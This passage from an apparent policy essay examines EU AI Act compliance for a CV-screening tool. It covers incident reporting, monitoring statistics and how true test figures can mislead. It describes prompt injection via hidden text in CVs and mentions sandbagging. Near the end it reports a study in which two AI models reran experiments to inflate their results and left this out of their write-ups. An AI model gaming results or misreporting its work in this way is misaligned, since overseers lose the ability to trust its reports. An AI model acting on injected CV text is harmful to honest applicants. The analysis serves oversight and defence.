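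Because the post-market monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, the firm should record any change to a threshold with its date and reason. A reader can then see, for example, whether the firm raised a threshold from 2% to 5% the week after a poor test result.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the tool now handles 200,000 CVs a month, and applicants have manipulated only 0.1% of them, a far smaller share than in the earlier examples. The firm runs a detector that catches 80% of manipulated CVs and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones.

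Of the 200 manipulated CVs, it catches 160 and misses 40. It also flags 1% of the 199,800 honest CVs, which is 1,998. In total the firm gets 2,158 alarms, and only 160 of them, about 7%, are real. In general, with s for the share of attacks caught, f for the false alarm rate and p for the share of CVs that are manipulated:

share of alarms that are real = s × p ÷ (s × p + f × (1 − p))

The result depends heavily on p, which the firm doesn't know. If applicants had manipulated 5% of the CVs, the same detector would raise 8,000 true alarms and 1,900 false ones, so about 81% of the alarms would be real. A provider that tests its detector on a set in which half the CVs are manipulated will get a figure near 99%, and could find that the figure is much lower after release.

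At three minutes per alarm, checking all 2,158 takes about 108 hours a month, or roughly two-thirds of one employee's time. This is feasible for the firm, but the employee may start to dismiss alarms without checking them properly after the first few hundred false ones. As a second automatic check, the tool could score each flagged CV with and without the suspicious text and keep the alarm only if the score changes. If this check kept 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, 144 true and about 100 false alarms would remain, so most alarms would be real. The tool would also miss 16 more attacks.

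The plan counts manipulations that a person has confirmed, because a count of unchecked alarms is nearly useless for spotting a trend. If the number of manipulated CVs doubled to 400, total alarms would rise from 2,158 to 2,316, or about 7%. A popular new CV template could easily cause the same increase.

The firm can measure the 80% figure only on attacks it knows about, and the detector might catch nothing when a new technique is used. To find what it misses, the firm has to read CVs that raised no alarm, and the choice of which ones to read makes a large difference. A random sample of 1,000 from all the unflagged CVs has about an 18% chance of containing at least one of the 40 missed attacks. About 15,000 CVs a month reach the top 30 for their vacancy. If 20 of the 40 missed attacks are among them, a sample of 1,000 from that group has about a 75% chance of containing at least one, though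 the reviewer still has to recognise it.

### Why a successful attack can look like good performance

A successful attack gives an applicant a high score and a sensible explanation, just as the tool should for a good candidate. If 40 CVs with undetected attacks each gain 33 points, the average score across 200,000 CVs rises by less than 0.01 points. Response times and error rates don't change.

Some performance figures may even improve. Many providers would measure a tool's quality by how often recruiters invite the applicants it ranks highly. A recruiter who trusts the score invites the applicant with the white text, and the monitoring system counts the invitation as a correct prediction. If the firm then fine-tunes the next version on recruiters' decisions, the applicant's CV, including the hidden instruction, becomes a training example of a strong candidate.

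A lack of complaints is weak evidence for a similar reason. Suppose 200 manipulated CVs reach the top 30 in a year. Employers interview 100 of those applicants and hire 20, of whom 15 do the job well enough. The other five disappoint, but only one of their managers suspects the software, so the firm receives a single report, perhaps eight months after the attack. These numbers are invented, but cases do go undetected at every one of these steps. The honest applicants pushed out of the top 30 have the best reason to complain, but they don't know that anything happened.

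If the firm receives three complaints the following year, attacks may have tripled, or a newspaper may have written about white text in CVs. The number of complaints alone doesn't show which happened, so a monitoring report should also give the number of CVs the firm examined, how it chose them, and how many of its own planted attacks the detector caught.

### Which attacks count as serious incidents

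Article 73 requires providers to report "serious incidents" to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act in the country where the incident occurred. If the developer of a general-purpose model builds a high-risk system on its own model, most such reports go to the AI Office instead under the 2026 amendment. Article 3(49), in Osborne Clarke's copy, defines an incident or malfunction as serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights".

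The Commission had to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. It published a draft that September, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (European Commission, 2025), but no final version appears to be public as of early December 2026. The draft still has blanks where examples should go, so providers should treat it as a sign of the Commission's thinking rather than as settled guidance.

Under the draft, a system malfunctions if it fails to uphold the performance that the provider stated in its technical documentation. A malfunction is therefore easier to establish when the documentation gives a precise figure than when it mentions only "appropriate safeguards". For example, if the provider wrote that fewer than 2% of attacks succeed and the real figure turns out to be 10%, the system has malfunctioned.

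A malfunction still has to lead to one of the listed harms. For the hiring tool, the only one likely to matter is the infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, which the European Commission interprets narrowly in its draft. Providers would have to report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" (the Charter is the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights). One of the Commission's examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender.

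The applicant with the white text falls well short of the reporting threshold. She displaced one person, and not because of that person's ethnicity or gender. Even the CV-writing service with 5,000 customers may not reach it, because even at that scale the honest applicants lose their places more or less at random, and it is hard to identify an obligation that anyone infringed. A firm could therefore discover that thousands of applicants had beaten its tool and repair it without having to report anything under Article 73.

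The narrower reading is probably right. A wider one is arguable because the AI Act's purposes include protecting fundamental rights, so a breach of Article 15(5) might itself infringe an obligation "intended to protect" them. But almost any breach of the high-risk requirements would then be a serious incident, which would make the rest of the definition largely redundant. The draft also gives the practical objection that authorities would receive many reports on which they need not act. Under the narrower reading, however, incident reports will be a poor guide to how often attacks succeed.

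Other attacks on the same tool would qualify. If somebody poisoned the training data so that the tool marked down applicants from one ethnic group, the result would closely match the draft's example. An attacker who extracted the details of 50,000 past applicants would probably also cause a reportable incident, because data protection is a Charter right. In both cases, the duty to report depends on who was harmed and how, rather than on the attack itself. Data protection law has separate rules on notifying a breach like the second.

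Under the draft, a system does not count as the cause of an incident if its users caused the incident through wrong or unexpected use. This exclusion should not cover a manipulated CV, though a provider might argue that it does. The user is the employer, who used the tool as intended, and a provider of hiring software can hardly call hidden text unexpected in 2028.

A provider may still have to report an attack that causes none of the listed harms, under Article 20(2). When a provider becomes aware that its system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable, it must investigate the causes and inform the market surveillance authority, even if nobody has yet been harmed. An attack wording that works nine times in ten might well create such a risk. But the provider itself judges whether the risk is acceptable, and if it would rather not report,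 it has plenty of room to decide that it is.

### Deadlines, and repairs that destroy evidence

A provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives the outer limits, which run from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident:

- 15 days in the ordinary case.
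- 10 days if somebody has died.
- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means one that harms people's collective interests in several member states.

If the poisoned hiring tool disadvantages the same ethnic group in Germany, France and Spain at once, the firm may have only two days to report it. It can send an incomplete report and finish it later, which it will nearly always need to do for an attack. Two days may be enough to see that something is wrong with the ranking, but tracing the problem to a batch of training data could take weeks.

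An employer that identifies a serious incident must inform the firm immediately, which the Commission's draft interprets as within 24 hours. If the firm doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the draft treats it as unreachable, and its reporting duties as provider pass to the employer. A firm of sixty people should therefore have someone check the incident inbox every day, including weekends.

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft lists software updates, configuration changes, overwritten training data and modified log files among such changes. This requirement is in tension with good security practice, since an engineer who finds that a hidden instruction is working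 will want to add a filter within the hour.

The firm can preserve evidence of the incident without delaying the fix for long. The Act requires the provider to inform the authorities before making such a change, but not to wait for their permission, and Article 20 requires immediate correction. The firm can therefore save a complete copy of the version that failed, send the authority a short message, and then install the filter. It can't save a copy of a model that its supplier hosts, so it needs a promise in the supply contract that the old version will stay available for some months after an incident.

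Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026, but it has no practical effect on hiring tools before December 2027, for the same reasons as Article 72.

The reporting duty also depends on what a provider can find out. A provider that deletes its logs after six months may never establish that a causal link was even likely, and it then has nothing to report. A provider with better records will report more incidents and may look as if it has the worse product.

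### Exploited vulnerabilities under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, has required manufacturers of products with digital elements to report severe security incidents and any *actively exploited vulnerability* since 11 September 2026. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, says on its website that this term requires reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has used the weakness in a system "without permission of the system owner". According to the European Commission's web page *Cyber Resilience Act*, manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix for the vulnerability becomes available. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month.

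| | Serious incident (AI Act) | Exploited vulnerability (Cyber Resilience Act) |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A listed harm | Reliable evidence of exploitation, with or without harm |
| **First deadline** | 2, 10 or 15 days | 24 hours |
| **Recipient** | Usually the national market surveillance authority | National cybersecurity response team and ENISA |
| **Products already on sale** | Exempt unless the design changes significantly | Covered |
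| **White text that lifts one CV** | Probably not reportable | Probably reportable, if the product is in scope |

The Cyber Resilience Act has the better reporting trigger for gathering evidence about attacks. The manufacturer reports a weakness once, however many people have exploited it, which also addresses the concern about overwhelming the authorities with reports. If 200 applicants succeed with the same hidden instruction, the authorities receive one report about the technique, whereas a duty to report each manipulated ranking would produce 200.

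It is less certain how well prompt injection fits the definition. "Without permission" raises the same question about the applicant as "unauthorised third party" does in Article 15(5), and the answer is probably the same. "Malicious" may be too strong a word for an applicant who wants an interview. The reporting form, as ENISA describes it, includes fields such as a CVE number, which identifies a flaw in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A language model's tendency to follow instructions in documents isn't a faulty line of code and may have no CVE number, but the reporter has to give one only where it exists.

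Competitors who license the same language model may also have the same weakness. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, guidance from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, the maker of the final product must report an exploited vulnerability in a third-party component once it confirms that its own product is affected. The firm should therefore test its own tool promptly when a supplier warns it of a vulnerability. Unfortunately, under this wording a firm that never tests may never have to report, because it never confirms that its product is affected.

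The firm's duty to report may depend on how it delivers its software. If the same hidden instruction defeated both the plug-in and the browser version, the firm would probably have to report it within 24 hours for the plug-in and have no duty to report it for the browser version.

The reports go mainly to people who do not supervise AI. The response teams pass some information to market surveillance authorities, but the Commission's draft on serious incidents leaves for later how the two regimes relate. ENISA also plans to accept voluntary reports of near misses, such as an attack that a recruiter happened to catch, but as of October 2026 its platform could not yet receive them.

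### What reports about medical devices have shown

Medical devices offer the best evidence of how monitoring and incident reporting work over time, because their manufacturers have had to do both for decades. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. The malfunction category is wider than anything in Article 73 because it includes events that harmed nobody. The reports go into MAUDE, a public database run by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

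In *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (2025), Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues searched the database for reports about roughly 950 devices with AI functions that the FDA had authorised between 2010 and 2023. They found fewer than a thousand reports, nearly all about a handful of products, especially a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. Hundreds of other devices had no reports.

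Hundreds of AI devices are very unlikely to have worked for years without a reportable fault. Differences in how manufacturers notice and report problems, and in how widely hospitals use each device, are a better explanation. Babic and colleagues conclude that the reporting system is not adequate for judging the safety of AI devices. Many reports lack basic information, and the standard categories don't suit gradual problems, such as a model losing accuracy as its patients change. A slow rise in successful attacks on a hiring tool would also be hard to report as a single event.

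An earlier study, *More than Algorithms* (Lyell et al., 2023), classified 266 reports about devices that use machine learning, filed between 2015 and 2021. Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of the events. Only 16% of the reports described actual harm, while 66% described a hazard that could have caused it, so most of them would not have been filed under a rule that covered only harm.

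Neither study looked for attacks, so they can't show how often anyone attacks medical AI. The database can't be used to calculate failure rates because it doesn't record how often doctors use each device, and the FDA warns against using it that way. The comparison with hiring also has limits. A wrong glucose reading can make a patient ill within hours, and the patient can repeat the test with another device. A rejected applicant has no second result to compare, so a reporting system for hiring tools will probably miss an even larger share of failures.

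European device makers' reports under the AI Act won't fill the gap, because Article 73(10) limits them to infringements of fundamental-rights obligations. Manufacturers report harm to patients under medical device law instead. If an attacker makes an X-ray system miss a tumour, that report will describe the missed tumour, but it will mention the attack only if the manufacturer looked for one.

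## How accurate and complete documentation can still mislead

An inspector could read the hiring firm's whole technical file in 2029, find that it covers every point of Annex IV and that every statement she checks is true, and still wrongly conclude that the tool is hard to fool. The Act allows fines for giving authorities misleading information, but nobody at the firm may have meant to mislead her, because the people who wrote the file could just as easily have drawn the same false conclusion from its true statements.

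### Averaging over attacks

Suppose the testers try ten types of attack, with 100 attempts each. Nine types succeed 1% of the time. The tenth, a fake reference letter that addresses the software in ordinary black type, succeeds 60% of the time. The overall rate is:

(9 × 1 + 60) ÷ 1,000 = 6.9%

This figure would be a good guide if applicants picked a type of attack at random. But anyone who can compare the results, such as the CV-writing service with its trial account, will pick the fake letter and succeed 60% of the time.

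Extra testing can make the average even less useful. If the testers add 50 more types of attack that each succeed 1% of the time, the total becomes 119 successes in 6,000 attempts, or just under 2%. The tool now meets the firm's threshold, although nobody has changed the tool and the fake letter works as well as before. The testers may even have added the 50 types to be thorough.

The gap is also large in real tests. *Auto-ART* (2026) attacked ten image classifiers under several ways of limiting changes to a picture, when their published scores had covered only one. Their average robustness fell by 12.3 percentage points, and their robustness to the worst kind of attack fell by 23.5 points.

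A provider that reports only its most successful attack can still understate the risk, because an attacker can choose a different attack for each input (Goodfellow, 2018, *New CleverHans Feature*). If 100 attacks each work on a different 1% of CVs, the best single attack has a success rate of 1%, but every CV is vulnerable to one of them, so robust accuracy is 0%. An applicant who gets only one upload can't exploit this, but a service that sees the score of every version can.

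Averages over applicants can mislead in the same way. A figure such as 90% robust accuracy gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack, according to *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026). In one of the firm's earlier tests, 12 of 300 CVs moved into the top 30, a rate of 4%. If all 12 were among the 40 CVs ranked just below the cut-off, the rate for those applicants was 30%. Such clustering is likely, because *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) found that when candidates differ in quality, manipulation has a weaker effect on average but can still change the outcome near the cut-off.

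The inspector can uncover all of this by asking for the highest success rate for any one attack and for any one group of CVs.

### Choosing a favourable metric

A provider can also report a lower attack success rate by dividing the number of successful attacks by all inputs instead of by attempted attacks. *ResumeShield* (2026), which presents a defence and a benchmark for CV screening, cites a study of about 200,000 real CVs in which around 1% contained hidden instructions. If 60% of those instructions had worked, a provider could truthfully write that manipulation distorted only 0.6% of its scores.

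The number of attempts matters just as much. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack got through that model's defences 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. A provider could quote any of these figures, and a reader couldn't derive the others from it. If the attempts were independent, a 4.7% rate would grow to 38% after ten attempts and over 99% after 100.

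Researchers make this mistake in comparisons. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a study of two methods for getting a chatbot to comply with harmful requests. The study reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for the older one. But its own method drew 392 answers to each request and used a program to select the most promising, while the older method drew one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. They also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to an older chatbot, Llama 2, asking each one 50 times at a setting that makes answers vary a lot and using no other trick. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success.

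Errors by the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded, can also distort a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed exactly half the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of the answers from each correctly. For the first system, the judge recognises 76% of the real successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. For the second, those figures are 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. A firm that used such a judge to compare two base models could pick one over the other even though both were equally vulnerable.

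For any success rate in the file, the inspector should therefore ask what the denominator is, how many attempts the attacker got for each success, and how often the judge was wrong about this particular system.

### Unreported test runs

Suppose attacks on the tool really succeed 3% of the time, and the firm passes any version that shows a rate of 2% or less in 300 attempts. The tool will pass a test by chance about 20% of the time. If the firm runs the test five times, the chance of at least one pass is about 68%. The firm can then file the report of a passing run, in which every number is correct.

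Annex IV covers "all test reports", so leaving out four signed reports would make the file incomplete. But the team may sincerely regard the first four runs as rehearsals. One had a bug in the script, another used an old set of CVs, and nobody wrote a report on either. People are much more likely to find such faults in a run that went badly.

Chatbot Arena, a high-stakes public ranking of chatbots, shows how accurate scores can mislead. Visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. That difference is within the margin of error, yet four other models ranked between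 the copies. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same ranking, but the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on their opinion of the organisers.

The best thing for an inspector to ask for is the number of times anyone started the test, including runs the team stopped or discarded. If the file refers to test log 2028-02-D, the inspector should ask to see logs A, B and C.

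### Testing something other than the product

The version tested may have the same number as the version on sale and still differ from it. Suppose a large employer complains that the hidden-text check holds back too many decorative CVs, and the firm's support team switches the check off for that customer. The software is still version 2.4, and the file still correctly describes how version 2.4 performed with the check on. To detect the change, the inspector has to compare the test settings with those each customer uses today.

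Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the model ranked on Chatbot Arena was the one the public could use. A developer can be honest about such a gap by disclosing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the company tested the model as an agent "without the additional safeguards we apply in production". Readers then know that the results describe the model without those safeguards, and that the product may well do better.

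The difference between a model and a system built on it can also mislead the buyer. The technology news site VentureBeat reported on Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 prompt injection attempts succeeded. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Additional safeguards reduced the last figure to 57.1%. If a firm built an agent that operates a graphical interface on this model and wrote "0% attack success rate in the supplier's tests", it would be quoting an accurate result from a different setting than the one its agent works in.

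For a hiring tool, the other applicants are part of the setting too. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* found that hidden self-promotion helped a candidate most when few others used it, and that the benefit collapsed when many did. If the firm's testers always plant one manipulated CV among 399 honest ones, they may overstate how much each manipulated CV would gain if there were 50. They also won't learn how far 50 manipulated CVs would together push down the honest applicants. The inspector should ask which parts of the real situation the test left out.

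### Measures without results, and ticked boxes

A file may accurately state that "the model's prompt contains a defence against manipulated CVs" without giving any evidence that the defence works. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) tested a defence of this general kind on CV screening. For one model, it reduced the success rate of instructions in the document's metadata from 37.8% to 26.4%, and of instructions in three other positions in the CV by 8 to 12 percentage points. These figures are averages over several methods of attack, and some attacks in the study succeeded more than 80% of the time. The inspector needs the success rate with and without the defence. Success should be defined by the screening outcome, as in *ResumeShield* and the firm's own tests, because a filter that removes 95% of hidden instructions achieves little if the remaining 5% contain the ones that change the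 outcome.

Checklists make the omission easier to overlook. A firm that made 1,200 attempts and one that made ten can both answer "yes" to "Has the provider carried out adversarial testing?" *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) warns that even a good result may reflect a weak attack rather than a strong defence. A better checklist would ask for the worst result and what the firm changed because of it, which is hard to answer without a real test.

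More detailed scoring schemes have a similar limit. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Ghaderi, 2026) scored twelve well-known papers on whether they disclosed details such as the test software, the model's settings and the cost. The eight papers on agents averaged 0.38 out of 1, and the four on simpler tests averaged 0.66. Ghaderi did the scoring alone, in one pass. He stresses that a high score doesn't make a result trustworthy. A paper that fully describes a badly designed test could still score 1.

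### How good published tests and disclosures are

A provider may prefer a published benchmark to its own attacks because outsiders designed it, but the quality of these benchmarks varies widely. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined their *construct validity*, meaning how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The researchers started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They used a keyword search, a language model and then human readers to select 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, and 29 experts answered a fixed set of questions about each.

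Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the experts judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. When a supplier reports that its new model resists 96% of the attacks in a benchmark and the old one 94%, a reader often cannot tell whether the difference is due to chance.

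The experts' reviews relied on judgement, and when a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, the two agreed only moderately. Most of the benchmarks measured abilities such as reasoning, so the percentages can't be applied directly to tests of resistance to attack. Safety benchmarks may well have worse definitions, since Bean and colleagues single out alignment as a field where terms such as "harmlessness" have no agreed meaning.

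*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reached similar conclusions by reviewing about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticised benchmarks. The researchers work at the EU's Joint Research Centre, though the views are their own. They grouped the criticisms into nine problems, beginning with how developers collect, label and document the test data. Because they looked for criticism, and found it by following references from well-cited papers, their review can't show how common each problem is. It does identify some that a reader of a technical file might miss. Scores on safety benchmarks often rise with a model's general ability, so a supplier can present a more capable model as a safer one. Models may also behave differently when tested, and the review cites research showing that developers can make them underperform on purpose (*sandbagging*).

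The research group Epoch AI began publishing reviews of individual benchmarks in October 2026. In an early batch of eight, it verified one, found three flawed, and did not have enough information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Eight benchmarks are far too few for a general estimate, but a provider who cites a benchmark should check whether anyone has reviewed it.

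Company disclosures are no more complete. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large AI models on 100 indicators, each recording whether the company discloses a particular fact. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average in 2024 was 58, but the researchers have since changed many of the indicators and added new companies, which may explain part of the fall.

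Companies usually published results of their safety evaluations, but often with too little detail for others to repeat the evaluations. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so the hiring firm can't tell whether a supplier had trained its model on a benchmark's attacks.

Even a score of 95 on the index isn't evidence that a model resists attack, because the index measures disclosure. Disclosure can also make a company look worse. In mid-2026, VentureBeat compared what four developers had published about prompt injection. Anthropic gave results for four settings and for repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for one setting, and Google gave none. The article's headline was about a weakness in Anthropic's browser agent, which VentureBeat could report because Anthropic had published the figure.

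### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) reports that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team drew it up, and that the defence company QinetiQ acted in an independent role. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

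Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer the government asked to investigate, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It contained many errors and missed the main dangers. In passages reprinted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he traces the failure to a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people involved therefore treated the safety case as paperwork. He concluded that with proper care they would have found the fire risk and the aircraft would not have been lost.

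The Nimrod file is only a partial example of true statements that mislead, because it also contained errors. But the belief behind it, that the aircraft was safe, rested on the true statement that it had flown for 30 years. That record was decent evidence about faults that show up in ordinary flying, but poor evidence about a rare combination of leaking fuel and a source of heat. Authors who already believed the aircraft was safe had little reason to notice the difference.

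The hiring firm could easily repeat this reasoning. By 2029 it may be able to write that its tool has scored 400,000 CVs without a confirmed attack. That statement would be just as true if the detector had missed every attack. An inspector could ask the authors what they had expected beforehand to find, and which result would have changed their minds.

### Files drafted by AI

By 2028 the firm will probably ask a language model to draft its documentation from its test logs. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) gives a reason for caution. Epoch AI asked two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a better training method, and gave each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Neither came close to a method that human researchers had recently published. Both reran nearly identical experiments until random variation made their results look better, and their working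 notes show that they recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both models also overstated how new their methods were.

Owen and Bye note that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". A reviewer who checked each sentence against the records would have found little to correct, because the problem was what the models left out. The evidence covers two models on one research task, and newer models exist. A model also has less to gain from writing up somebody else's tests than from writing up its own. But a firm that lets an agent run the attack tests and then describe them would recreate the experiment's conditions quite closely.

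The firm can guard against this by having its test software count the runs started, attempts and successes and insert the figures in the file, so that the model writes only the explanation. A person should then check the draft against the list of all runs for omissions. The drafting model should not see the attack texts in the logs, because it may follow instructions in them. Inspectors have also long treated sloppy writing as a sign of a careless author, which they cannot do when a model has polished the draft.

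### Remedies

One remedy is to fix the test plan in advance. Article 9 already requires the firm to define its metrics and thresholds beforehand, so adding a stopping rule and sending an outsider a hash of the plan before the first attempt takes little extra work. The firm then can't switch to a more favourable metric unnoticed. A fixed plan suits adaptive attacks less well, because a good tester follows up whatever looks promising. The plan should therefore fix the testers' time and budget but not the wording of their attacks, and the report should mark any analysis the firm added later.

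A firm could still carry out five plans and file one, so it also has to report every run. Singh and colleagues propose this for Chatbot Arena, asking the organisers to publish every score permanently and limit how many versions a company may test in private. The hiring firm can have its software number each run automatically and add a line for it to the file, with a reason if the team discarded the run. It also helps to keep the result of each attempt, because Chouldechova and colleagues found that readers often can't correct a misleading rate without such detailed records. The team could get round the rule by rehearsing on a laptop that isn't connected to the log. It might also test less if every bad result stays on file.

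The third remedy is a structured safety argument with recorded objections. The firm states a claim, such as "fewer than 2% of attacks by a CV-writing service succeed against version 2.4", and links it to the evidence and assumptions it depends on. Somebody who didn't build the tool then challenges the argument, and the firm keeps both the objections and the answers on file. An entry might read: "Nobody tested instructions in page footers. Raised by the external tester on 3 February 2028. Not yet answered." The inspector would have learned more from such an entry than from another page of successful tests.

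The Nimrod had a safety case, so the format alone offers little protection. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" so that authors start by looking for danger, and he repeated the proposal in a 2017 speech, *Zen and Safety Cases*. He blamed the old system for "paper safety" and listed among its faults audits that covered only the process. According to the December 2009 statement *Nimrod Review*, the government kept safety cases but promised a new approach to them, and accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations.

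For a firm of sixty people, reporting every run is the best place to start, because software can do most of it and an outsider can check it. Recording objections could achieve more, since a critic can raise an attack that nobody planned to test, but the firm must find someone competent who is free to raise unwelcome objections. None of the three remedies makes a weak attack stronger.

### The case for imperfect documentation

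Documentation with these weaknesses can still be worth the effort, because writing things down changes what companies do. A firm that has to state an attack success rate must first measure it. Once the firm has written "fewer than 2%", customers and authorities can hold it to that figure.

The transparency index provides some evidence for this. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to report on themselves for the first time. Wan and colleagues write that companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and that every company that had also taken part in 2023 disclosed something new. Some set up internal processes to prepare the reports. In 2025, companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than those that hadn't.

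The effect may not last without pressure. AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies in the index, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. The difference between signatories and other companies is small and comes mostly from matters such as usage policies. It may exist because open companies are more willing to sign. All of this evidence concerns disclosure and doesn't show that any company made its models harder to attack. Developers at the start-up that Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied saw almost no value in documentation beyond compliance.

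Documentation can also do harm by reassuring people who would otherwise have checked for themselves. Haddon-Cave described the Nimrod safety case as the best opportunity to prevent the accident. An employer who trusts a well-written file may likewise stop reading CVs from outside the top 30. The danger is smaller if the provider publishes an attack success rate, even one based on a favourable metric, because critics can recalculate it. For example, reporters needed only Anthropic's figures for repeated attempts to show how quickly a low success rate grows.

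## Who checks the documentation and what they can find

The inspector who reads the hiring firm's file in 2029 is hypothetical, and a firm like this one might never be inspected. Critics can recalculate a flattering success rate only if someone outside the company sees the figures. The system's purpose mostly determines whether anyone outside the company must check the documentation before the system is sold.

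### The routes to market under Article 43

Article 43 prescribes *internal control*, in which no notified body takes part, for hiring tools and every other Annex III use except biometrics. Under Annex VI, in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17 and examines its own technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the Section 2 requirements. It also verifies that its design process and post-market monitoring match the documentation. Annex VI does not prohibit the developer who wrote the hidden-text filter from also deciding that the filter is good enough.

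Before selling the tool, the firm also registers it in an EU database. The public can read the entry, which includes the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. Because the instructions must give the tested level of cybersecurity, a journalist or an attacker will be able to look it up without a trial account. The technical file stays with the firm, and the tool could score 400,000 CVs a year for several years before any outsider read it.

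Article 43(6) allows the Commission to require notified bodies to assess other Annex III uses, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether the notified bodies have the capacity to do the work. The Commission does not appear to have used this power as of early December 2026.

A provider of a biometric system can choose between internal control and an outside check by a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or *common specifications* that the European Commission writes itself. Any other provider must go to a notified body. No harmonised standard covers the Section 2 requirements yet, and the Commission told the European Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications "at this stage". So all biometric systems would need an outside check for now, but some will no longer get one once harmonised standards arrive. Where police, immigration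 or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

AI in products under Section A of Annex I follows the procedure in the product's own law, with the Section 2 requirements added. The amended Article 43(3), which the Future of Life Institute reprints, also adds an assessment of the quality management system and later audits. Some product laws let a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards assess its own product. Under the amendment, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all of Section 2, which nobody can do yet. But the same paragraph provides that classification as high-risk "does not affect the choice" of procedure, so a manufacturer, such as a toy maker, may be unsure which rule prevails.

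### What a notified body may do beyond reading

Under Annex VII, a notified body starts with the technical file. If it needs the training, validation and testing data for its task, the provider must give it full access. The body can also require more evidence or more tests from the provider, and if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. When all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, it can make a reasoned request for access to the trained model, including its parameters.

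Suppose a provider of face recognition reports that 20 people tried to avoid a match by wearing make-up and that all 20 failed. If the attempts were independent, this result is compatible with the attack succeeding up to about 14% of the time. A notified body that does this calculation can demand 300 attempts or run them itself, but one whose staff have never heard of make-up attacks may be satisfied with 20, or with none. The usefulness of these powers therefore depends on how much the assessors know about attacks.

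Under Annex VII, if the training data don't meet the requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying for another assessment. A notified body that finds a poisoned batch can therefore refuse to accept a promise to filter the outputs instead. After certification, the body audits the provider periodically and may test the system again. A certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years before the body has to reassess the system.

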